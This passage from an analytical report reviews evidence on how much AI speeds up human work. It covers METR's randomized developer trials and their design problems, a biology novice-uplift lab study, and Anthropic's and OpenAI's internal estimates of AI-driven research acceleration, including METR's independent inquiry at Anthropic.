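The lower limit of the estimated slowdown is 2%, so the evidence that AI slowed these developers down at all is not overwhelming. The evidence against a large speedup, which almost everyone had expected, is much stronger.

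### What people expected and believed

| Source | Change in time when AI is allowed |
|---|---|
| Forecast by 34 economists | −39% |
| Forecast by 54 machine-learning experts | −38% |
| Developers' forecast before the tasks | −24% |
| Developers' belief afterwards | −20% |
| Measured | +19% |

After weeks of working both with and without AI, the developers still thought it had sped them up when it had slowed them down. Yet their forecasts of how long tasks would take were fairly good, with correlations of about 0.6 with the actual times, and AI didn't slow them down on the tasks where they expected it to help most. So people may know which tasks AI helps with more without knowing whether it helps overall.

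This is a reason to be careful with surveys, including AI companies' surveys of their own staff. In a METR (2026) survey of technical workers, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains in the value of their work, possibly because they knew about the 2025 trial.

Becker and colleagues looked at 21 possible explanations for the slowdown and found evidence for five. Developers were too optimistic about AI and may have used it when they shouldn't have. They already knew their projects, so AI had less to add, and it did worse on large, complicated code like theirs. It also lacked unwritten knowledge, such as which odd-looking line an older version still depended on. Finally, it was unreliable. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions and spent about 9% of their time checking and cleaning up its output.

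A common objection to the result is that the developers were inexperienced with the tools. One developer had more than 50 hours of experience with Cursor and worked faster with AI. But a second developer, who was slower with AI, later told METR that they had over 100 hours of experience. Counting both, the speedup among experienced users falls from about 25% to roughly zero. Two people are too few to confirm or refute the objection.

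The time measurements seem reliable. Screen recordings showed a slowdown of 25%, compared with 24% from the developers' own reports on the same tasks. Only 3 of 54 recordings showed a developer using AI when it wasn't allowed.

The trial's main limitation as evidence about long tasks is that METR asked developers to choose tasks of at most two hours or to split up longer ones. Although the trial lasted for months, its results are about many short pieces of work. They don't show whether AI would speed up or slow down someone who spends a week on one problem, where an early suggestion could save or waste days.

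### The follow-up and what went wrong

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer AI tools. Ten of the original developers returned and 47 new ones joined, from a wider range of projects. They submitted more than 800 tasks from 143 code repositories. METR cut the pay to $50 an hour but otherwise kept much the same design.

METR (2026) reported in February that the returning developers took 18% less time with AI (95% interval from 38% less to 9% more) and the new ones took 4% less (from 15% less to 9% more). Neither result is statistically significant. If the returning developers' original and new results are independent, chance alone would produce a difference this large between them only about 1 time in 40. But METR considers its data very weak evidence for the size of the improvement, because the developers and tasks in the second trial were no longer a fair sample.

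Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Of those who took part, between 30% and 50% told METR that they had withheld tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take 20 hours by hand.

A trial can miss most of the time AI saves if developers withhold a few tasks. For example, a developer might have ten tasks that would each take two hours without AI. If AI saves 10% of the time on seven of them and 80% on the other three, it saves 31% overall. If the developer withholds those three, the trial will show a saving of only 10%, however carefully METR times the rest.

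| Problem | Likely effect on the measured uplift |
|---|---|
| Keen AI users stay out of the trial | Too low |
| Developers withhold tasks that suit AI | Too low |
| Lower pay gives people less reason to work without AI | Too low, because it worsens the two problems above |
| Developers drop tasks once they learn that AI is banned | Probably too low, if they drop the ones that are slowest by hand |
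| Developers do other work while agents run | Too low if they count the waiting time, too high if they leave out time spent supervising |
| AI changes the quality of the finished work | Could be either |

Most of these problems make AI look less useful than it is, and METR thinks its estimate is probably a lower bound. It believes developers were benefiting more from AI in early 2026 than a year earlier. One developer in the second trial completed none of the tasks where AI was banned.

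*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) uses METR's data to estimate how much the tasks and developers missing from the experiment could affect the result. The overall speedup in the data was 6%, with estimates for particular tasks and developers ranging from 5% to 25%. Giving more weight to the kinds of tasks and developers that AI seemed to help most raised the overall figure to 20%. This method was chosen to give a high estimate, but the 20% may still be too low, because someone who refuses to work without AI could gain more than anyone who took part.

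### Changing the design

When METR published the results, it said it would change the design and listed six alternatives. One is to run shorter, more intensive trials, possibly with higher pay. People may accept a few days without AI more readily than several weeks, but shorter trials would make long projects even harder to study. Another is to assign everyone the same tasks, so that nobody can withhold any. METR would then again have to build artificial tasks and find people suited to them.

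METR could also assign each developer, rather than each task, to work with or without AI. That would stop people from choosing tasks according to whether they suit AI, but even fewer would join if they might have to give up AI completely. The results would also be less precise because developers differ in speed. Suppose METR split 56 developers into two equal groups, and the natural logarithm of their average times had a standard deviation of 0.5 after allowing for task size. The 95% margin of error would be a factor of 1.3, too wide to detect a 20% time saving reliably.

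The other options are surveys, observation of developers' ordinary work, and further tests of AI agents working alone, none of which involve random assignment. METR (2026) tried out a form of observation on 5,305 records of seven of its own technical staff working with Claude Code in January 2026. A language model estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed to do the same work without AI. METR divided this estimate by the time the staff had spent, which it worked out from when they typed messages. The ratio ranged from about 1.5 to 13, depending on the person.

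METR treats these ratios as loose upper limits on uplift because people use AI where they expect it to work, and also for things they wouldn't otherwise have done. In one small sample, this extra work made up about 47% of the estimated time the work would have taken without AI. The estimates were also usually longer than those of the staff who had done the work.

Even a correct ratio would apply only to the hours that people spend with the AI agent. In METR's example, a researcher spends four hours a day working with Claude Code at four times the normal speed and four hours in meetings. They do 20 hours' worth of work in eight hours, an uplift of 2.5. But this calculation counts all the extra code as fully useful. If the researcher used to spend half the day coding and still needs the same mix of code and meetings, the old day's work now takes five hours, an uplift of 1.6.

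The person with the highest ratio usually ran more than two agents at once, while most of the others ran little more than one. METR's developer trials assigned AI one task at a time, so they may have missed much of the gain from running agents in parallel. A future trial could give people several tasks together, or one large task to divide among agents, and record the total time.

METR does not appear to have published another developer trial since then. Its *Notes*, a list of informal research updates, includes none up to 16 November 2026.

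### Trials inside companies

An employer can decide who gets a new tool, which makes it easier to recruit a large sample. *Engineering Signals of Human-AI Collaboration in the Agentic Coding Era* (2026) summarises three field experiments with 4,867 developers, in which access to AI increased the number of completed tasks by 26%. Less experienced developers gained more. The summary also shows that the effect can vary by workplace. Access to GitHub Copilot, an AI programming assistant, increased the number of code changes developers proposed each week by 13 to 22% at Microsoft, but by only 8 to 9% at Accenture.

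These experiments cover ordinary work over long periods, which short laboratory tests can't do. But the numbers of completed tasks and proposed changes are poor measures of output when people can split one job into several. Becker and colleagues also point out that the 26% came from AI less capable than GPT-4, so it is weak evidence about current agents.

Later field experiments also disagree. According to *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (2026), some found no significant change in the number of code changes that projects accepted, while another found a significant rise. Part of the disagreement may come from what researchers measure. In *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results*, Wittig and Mailach (2026) counted 187 measures of productivity and related outcomes across the studies they reviewed, and a typical study used five. A few months earlier, Kelly, Chowdhury and colleagues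 (2026) had proposed 33 guidelines to make such trials more consistent, in *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*.

### Eight weeks in a laboratory

Novices can be recruited for much longer trials than experts. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people in the Boston area with almost no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates. They came to a laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions, or 156 hours each, between late June and late August 2025. That is almost as long as the month-long attempts that evaluators struggle to get from experts.

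The researchers tested whether AI could help beginners learn laboratory skills involved in producing a virus from a known genetic sequence. These skills are useful in medicine but can also be misused. The researchers randomly assigned 77 people to use the internet and leading AI models, and 76 to use the internet alone. They blocked AI tools on the second group's computers and banned everyone from studying the subject outside the sessions. Only four people in the second group later reported using AI, and only occasionally. Restrictions like these are much easier to enforce in a supervised laboratory than among developers working at home.

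Few people dropped out. Participants received hourly pay and a bonus for completing the study, and 128 of the 153 (84%) attended at least 35 sessions. The average was 37 sessions, so the group spent about 22,600 hours in the laboratory, roughly nine times the hours of human work in METR's original time-horizon study.

METR (2026) put the total cost at $1.9 million, or about $84 for each hour of attendance, including staff and equipment. A team of four worked on the trial for more than a year. In the post, one of the trial's senior authors says finding people who can organise such studies is a bigger obstacle than money. The author also expects teams of experts to be harder to recruit than novices, and their success to be harder to define when the research is new.

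Only four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed the three core tasks. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 40% with AI and 19% without. With so few successes, the trial had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, so it can't rule out a substantial benefit. In a later analysis that combined all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.6 times.

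The participants' progress through the tasks was more informative. Hong and colleagues tracked 22 steps, and a larger share of the AI group completed 21 of them. The AI group succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner. Recording intermediate steps would also be useful in a month-long trial with experts, because many participants will probably not finish.

Long trials can also be out of date by the time they end. AI developers released four new leading models during this trial. Participants got access to GPT-5 only in the last few weeks, and the results appeared six months after the final session. METR's post suggests running large trials about twice a year to check the quicker tests that companies use before each release. That would work for models that a company can still restrict or withdraw, but not for those it has released for anyone to download.

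### Why uplift and time horizon can diverge

In early 2025, time-horizon measurements seemed to contradict the result of METR's first developer trial, in which developers were slower with AI. The trial's tasks took two hours on average, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a time horizon of about an hour. An AI agent with a one-hour horizon and a typical success curve should succeed at about 35% of two-hour tasks, which seems like enough to save developers time.

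Part of the explanation is that the two measurements use different people. Time horizons are based on how long capable newcomers take, while the developers in the trial had years of experience with their projects. If a newcomer would take five times as long as these developers, which is the low end of what METR found for repairs to its own software, a task that took them two hours would be a ten-hour task on METR's scale. The same curve predicts a success rate of only 12% for a task of that length.

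The standard of success also differs. An agent passes most of METR's tasks if a program accepts the result, but a real project has human reviewers. METR found that such reviewers would reject about half of recent AI agents' solutions that pass the automatic tests in SWE-bench Verified. In early results described by Becker and colleagues, agents running Claude 3.7 Sonnet often got the main part of a task right but left out documentation or tests, which the developer still had to write.

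A simple formula shows how these things combine. If someone gives a task to an agent and does it by hand when the agent fails, the expected time is:

T = p + w + c + (1 − q) × H

H is the time the person would need without AI, and q is the chance that the agent's work is good enough to use. When using the agent, the person spends p on writing instructions, w on waiting and c on checking the result. This saves time only if p + w + c is less than q × H.

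Suppose a task takes 120 minutes by hand, and the developer spends 10 minutes on instructions, 10 on waiting and 25 on checking:

| Chance that the agent's work is usable | Expected time | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 12% | 151 minutes | 26% longer |
| 35% | 123 minutes | 2% longer |
| 70% | 81 minutes | 32% shorter |
| 95% | 51 minutes | 58% shorter |

These inputs are invented, but they show how an agent that often succeeds alone can still slow people down. Uplift also has a ceiling, unlike time horizons. Even if the agent never failed, the developer would spend 45 minutes on a two-hour task, an uplift of about 2.7. To increase uplift further, the developer would have to spend less time instructing and checking the agent, or do something else while it works.

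Uplift can also be high even when the agent can't finish any task alone. The formula gives a failed attempt no value, but people can often use part of it. One developer in METR's first trial was new to a particular tool and thought the task would have taken three hours longer without AI. A time horizon doesn't measure that kind of help because it counts only complete successes.

To convert a time horizon into uplift, researchers would need measured values for every part of the formula. METR says this means measuring how long people spend on instructions, waiting, checking and writing code by hand, for tasks of different lengths and AI agents with different horizons. That would require detailed software logs or screen recordings. Becker and colleagues have a small set of such data, 84 hours of usable recordings labelled in intervals of about ten seconds, but it covers only the AI tools of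 early 2025 and mostly short tasks. It doesn't show how long people take to check a week's worth of an agent's work. If checking takes two days, the agent can save at most three of the five working days.

The formula also needs H, the time the work would take without AI. Evaluators struggle to measure this time for long tasks, and it gets harder as people stop working without AI. METR's study of its own staff used a language model's estimates instead, so an estimate of twice the true time would make the uplift look twice as large as it is.

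Researchers could avoid asking anyone to give up AI by randomly assigning an older or a newer model to each task. If they knew both models' time horizons, they could directly measure how much faster people work when the horizon doubles. They wouldn't learn the total uplift compared with no AI, and some developers might refuse the older model too. The gain may also be smaller than expected from the models' horizons, given the main finding of *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (2026).

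## What AI companies measure in their own research work

AI companies can study AI's effect on research without recruiting anyone or banning any tools, because their own staff use AI agents all day and leave detailed records. Their safety rules also require them to judge how close each new model is to doing a researcher's work. Anthropic at first expressed this partly in terms of how long tasks take people.

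### Thresholds in expert hours

Anthropic publishes a system card, a report on the model's abilities and risks, with each major model. In the card for Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, Anthropic equated certain scores on AI research tasks with hours of expert work. One task is to speed up a program that trains a small language model. Making the program four times as fast counted as four to eight hours of work for a skilled person, and the width of that range suggests that Anthropic estimated the time rather than measuring it. Claude Opus 4 had made the program about three times as fast in May 2025, and Opus 4.5 made it more than 16 times as fast.

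Such thresholds are useful mainly while models fail them. A model that can't do a day of expert work on a well-defined problem is very unlikely to replace the expert. Once a model passes, the evaluator knows only that it can do a day of one kind of work. By Opus 4.5, all of Anthropic's AI research tasks were close to saturation. Harder replacements would have needed to take experts weeks, which would have added cost and delay.

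Anthropic came to rely more on surveys of its staff. The median heavy user of Opus 4.5 reported that their productivity had doubled, and a few very high answers raised the average to more than triple. For Claude Mythos Preview, 4 of 18 respondents thought the model could replace an entry-level researcher after three months of work on its scaffolding, the software that lets a model use tools and keep track of a task. Even if those 18 were a random sample of Anthropic's researchers, the share of all its researchers who held this view could be anywhere from 6% to 48%. METR called such answers useful but hard to turn into a measure of how much AI speeds up the work.

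METR (2026) had already criticised an earlier survey, which Anthropic used in its risk report of February 2026. METR wanted a larger sample, more finely graded answers and different framing. It also found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a no, and objected that Anthropic's argument overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research long before it could replace anyone.

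Anthropic tracks model capabilities with AECI, its own version of Epoch AI's Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Up to Claude Opus 4.6, the scores of Anthropic's best models rose by about 13.6 points a year. Mythos Preview scored 5.8 points above that trend, which put it about five months ahead. Opus 4.7, a later but less capable model, scored only one point above the trend.

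In its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic asked whether the model could substitute for its research scientists and engineers, and whether AI had dramatically accelerated progress, which it defines as roughly doubling the pace. It concluded that Opus 5 wasn't close to substituting for these staff and that progress hadn't accelerated that much. According to the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, Anthropic estimated a speedup of at least 1.5 times in the card for Opus 5.5. Anthropic calculates such figures by comparing its progress with its own past progress, so it doesn't need to time experts.

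### OpenAI's task records

OpenAI's September 2026 report covers tasks that its researchers gave to coding agents in their own work. An AI classifier judged whether the agents succeeded, and OpenAI then sorted the tasks by the estimated time a human would need. OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain, as well as any point on its chart based on fewer than 50 sessions or 50 people. The report counts anyone in the research organisation as a researcher, including people who build infrastructure or manage projects.

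The November report, which uses an updated method, gives the share of tasks that agents completed without human intervention:

| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Agents succeed far more often with help. In the September data, more than half of the successful tasks in the longer band involved at least one intervention. This helps explain how OpenAI could announce in September that it had an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that can do well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. A month later, agents working alone still failed at about two thirds of tasks that would take a person between half a day and a full day.

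The kind of work makes a large difference. The figures below cover August to mid-October. Those for technical questions and for building environments come from a Russian news report, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

| Kind of work | Success without intervention |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs for problems | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
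| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments to train and test models | 29% |
| Writing code that runs finished models for users | 25% |

Agents also did better in broad categories that involve less building. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (2026) gives 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for research infrastructure.

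With differences this large, a change in the mix of tasks can change the overall success rate a lot even if the agents stay the same. Suppose researchers delegate only monitoring and code for running models, and agents always succeed at 79% of the monitoring tasks and 25% of the code tasks. If monitoring grows from a tenth of the tasks to half, the overall rate rises from 30% to 52%, nearly as large a rise as OpenAI reported for tasks of two to four hours. OpenAI gave a similar warning and said that the comparison doesn't isolate changes in capability, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026).

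The bias could also go the other way, because people tend to give better agents harder work. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026) found in *The Shift to Agentic AI* that, among individual users of OpenAI's agent Codex outside the company, the share who had made at least one request estimated to take a human more than eight hours rose nearly tenfold in the first half of 2026. Sorting tasks by estimated length corrects for some of this, but two three-hour tasks can differ greatly in how vague or unfamiliar they are.

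Leaving out uncertain outcomes adds to the margin of error. If the classifier couldn't judge 20 of every 100 tasks and agents succeeded at 46% of the rest, their true success rate across all 100 could be between 37% and 57%. The missing tasks probably include a disproportionate share of research with no clear result, which agents tend to do worse at.

Anthropic uses a similar measure with a looser standard, and reports that Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August. According to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación* (2026), "led" means that Claude could do most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervised. None of the work that Anthropic measured ran entirely without people. The 26% is not comparable with OpenAI's 46% or 35% because it is a share of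 all work, while OpenAI's figures are success rates.

### Real work and benchmark horizons

The futurist Ramez Naam, in *The Real World vs the Graphs*, uses OpenAI's records to argue that benchmarks greatly exaggerate what AI can do in practice. After raising the success rates to allow for ambiguous requests, impossible tasks and faulty tools, he calculates that OpenAI's agents succeed 80% of the time at tasks of about 16 minutes. For Google he gets about nine minutes, based on a similar chart, covering a single period, that Google DeepMind published with its Gemini Argon release. He compares these figures with benchmark horizons of roughly nine hours for OpenAI and six hours for Google, which are 33 and 41 times as long.

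Naam infers those benchmark horizons from scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, using a rule of thumb that the 80% horizon doubles with every five points. Todd made a similar conversion for Mythos Preview in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* and expected an 80% horizon of about six hours, but Naam reads METR's chart as showing about four. The conversion can therefore make the gap look larger. Analysts also disagree about whether METR's 80% horizons are too long.

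The choice of an 80% success rate matters even more. METR's curve can be fitted to OpenAI's two published bands by placing each at its midpoint, about 2.8 and 5.7 hours:

| Success rate | Horizon in March | Horizon in October |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| 80% | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

This check is rough because two points fix the curve exactly, so we can't test whether it has the right shape, and the 80% horizons lie far below the shortest tasks in the two bands. Still, the horizon at a 50% success rate doubled about every five months, while at 80% it hardly moved. Naam's finding that progress on real work has been very slow therefore seems to depend largely on the stricter success rate.

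Errors in the estimated times could cause much of that pattern. Random errors flatten the success curve, which shortens the 80% horizon far more than the 50% horizon. All of OpenAI's times are estimates, whereas METR has timed people on most of its shorter tasks.

At 50%, METR's recent measurements put the horizon of GPT-6 Astra at about a working week, still 18 times the 2.2 hours from OpenAI's records. Part of the difference may come from whose time is being counted. Contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers to make the same repairs to METR's software. Familiarity alone could account for most of the gap if OpenAI's estimates describe one of its own researchers, who knows the code and the project, but for much less if they describe any experienced engineer. Naam considers this explanation and allows for a tenfold difference, which isn't enough to explain his 33-fold and 41-fold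 gaps but would leave only a factor of about two at 50%.

The success criteria differ too. METR leaves an agent alone until it finishes or runs out of budget, whereas a researcher at OpenAI may step in because they have changed their mind or can't wait. The task then no longer counts as an autonomous success, even if the agent would have succeeded without help. Researchers' requests are also messier than METR's tasks, and agents succeed less often on messier tasks.

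That last difference supports Naam's practical point that a company shouldn't expect to hand over week-long projects just because a model has a week-long benchmark horizon, since the company has to use agents on its own messy work. His figures are less convincing as a measure of how far benchmarks overstate the models' abilities, because they reflect differences in familiarity, supervision and the quality of the time estimates as well as messiness.

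He may also be right that the gap is growing, though more slowly than he suggests. If benchmark horizons doubled every 3.6 months, they would have grown 3.9-fold between March and October. The 50% horizon from OpenAI's records grew 2.6-fold, so the gap would have widened by about half. Changes in what researchers delegate could explain the widening.

OpenAI could test these explanations by asking colleagues to do a random sample of the recorded tasks, then running agents on copies of the same tasks without interrupting them. Twenty tasks of about three hours each would take 60 hours of staff time, less time than one expert spent on a single TasteVal problem.

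### What staff report

OpenAI also asked 101 members of its research organisation how much of their team's computing, or how much of its headcount, they would give up to keep the best coding agents for three months. The median answers were 30% of the computing or 40% of the headcount. Infobae reports that in a smaller poll, 27 of 28 researchers preferred working with the newest internal model to having a mid-career engineer and a model from 2024.

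Asking people about a trade-off is better than asking "how much faster are you?", because they have to weigh AI against something whose value they know. The headcount answer gives a rough estimate of uplift. If a team of 60 with agents is worth as much as a team of 100 without them, each person is doing about 1.7 times as much (100 / 60), assuming a team's output is proportional to its size. If output grows only with the square root of the number of people, as it might when colleagues wait for the same computers, the uplift is about 1.3. The computing answer gives 1.4 if output is proportional to computing.

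The answers are also hypothetical, so respondents could give a high number without actually losing any colleagues. People who have reorganised their work around agents would need time to readjust, which makes three months without them seem especially bad. METR asked technical workers a related question in a survey, about how much money they would want in return for giving up AI tools, and also asked what they actually spent on them. Actual spending is harder to exaggerate, but it shows little about how much employees of an AI company value the tools, because their employer pays. In October, OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day at list prices, but that figure would rise if people simply switched to more expensive models.

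Direct estimates of speed can be much higher. In informal Slack polls, where Anthropic's staff voted with emoji, users of its most capable internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. Staff had reported half that for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Such reports are weak evidence of speed, since the developers in METR's first trial believed AI had made them faster when it had slowed them down.

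Even if the figure of 12 is correct, models may improve less than 12 times as fast, because AI may speed up only some of the work. For example, if tasks that originally took about 55% of the time become 12 times as fast and the rest stay the same, overall progress is twice as fast. The remaining tasks, such as waiting for training runs and deciding what to try next, then take up about nine tenths of the new total time. This calculation is simplified because people also use AI to do things they would otherwise have skipped. One Anthropic researcher said that people used to leave out experiments that would take a day or two to program.

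Counts of code have the same problem. Anthropic reported that its engineers were merging about eight times as much code in the second quarter of 2026, and Kwa argues that this makes an uplift of more than two plausible for its researchers. Some of his colleagues at METR dispute his assumptions. If coding used to take half an engineer's time and each piece of code still needed as much other work as before, even instant coding could only double output. An eightfold increase therefore means engineers now do much less other work on each piece, and the extra code may be worth less than the old code.

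Questions about particular ideas may be more informative than questions about speed. OpenAI's researchers credited people with every main idea they named behind GPT-6 Astra. For GPT-6.2 Astra, some researchers who work on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, said they developed ideas in conversation with Codex. One said the main idea was his own but worked well only after Codex suggested a change. People can misremember who thought of what, but a company could check their accounts against saved conversations.

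### METR's inquiry at Anthropic

Between 12 August and 29 October 2026, METR tried to establish how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research as a whole. It published its conclusions in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, data on training and computing, headcounts, staff surveys and spending on agents, and held about 15 interviews. Anthropic withheld a few things it considered too sensitive. METR accepted free use of Anthropic's models but no payment.

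Most of the METR staff involved concluded that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The main published evidence is AECI, which had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it had before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

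Anthropic had finished training three unreleased models between July and October, and these made a lasting acceleration seem more likely. Based on public releases alone, Mythos Preview could have been a single jump, with progress continuing at the old pace afterwards.

The interval understates the uncertainty, though, because it covers only errors in the models' scores, as Brinsa (2026) points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. When METR changed its assumptions about how the difficulty of the benchmark tasks is distributed, its estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and most of these versions fitted the data about equally well. With models from all developers included, the figure was 1.4. One reason for the difference could be that Anthropic progressed unusually slowly before late 2025, which would make its later progress look like a larger acceleration.

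OpenAI's data show a much smaller change. Its best models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on its own version of the index, 17% faster than the 14 points a year that Epoch AI measured for the whole field since late 2024. Even 17% may be too high, because OpenAI's models score better on OpenAI's version than on the original. The figures for Anthropic and OpenAI aren't directly comparable, since METR compared Anthropic with its own past and OpenAI's comparison is with the whole field.

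AI's share of Anthropic's acceleration is even harder to estimate. METR is confident that faster growth in training computing wasn't the cause. Its staff guess that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, but think other factors played a large part in late 2025. If the pace has doubled and the 80% is right, Anthropic would be progressing at about 1.2 times its old rate without AI's contribution. But one researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor, and Naam cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano in which higher spending and other inputs explain much of the acceleration. To measure AI's share properly, METR would need a comparable team working without AI.

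METR lists other ways it could be wrong. AECI may overstate progress on research as a whole because it mostly covers tasks with checkable answers. But METR may have given too little weight to signs that some growth rates had recently risen further.

Outsiders can't check most of this. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check, but argued in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster. METR acknowledged that readers have to rely on its judgement more than they should. That makes its independence important. Mother Jones notes that one of the report's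 co-authors received a job offer from Anthropic during the project and turned it down.

The inquiry also showed that a small difference in a very uncertain number can matter a great deal. In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic said that AI had significantly sped up its research but had not yet doubled its pace. According to Brinsa, the private version gave a central estimate just below a factor of two and added that the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

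No available measurement can distinguish 1.97 from 2. Anthropic could avoid the problem by treating the threshold as crossed once it can no longer rule out that it has been. Its tests measured in expert hours worked this way while models were still failing them.
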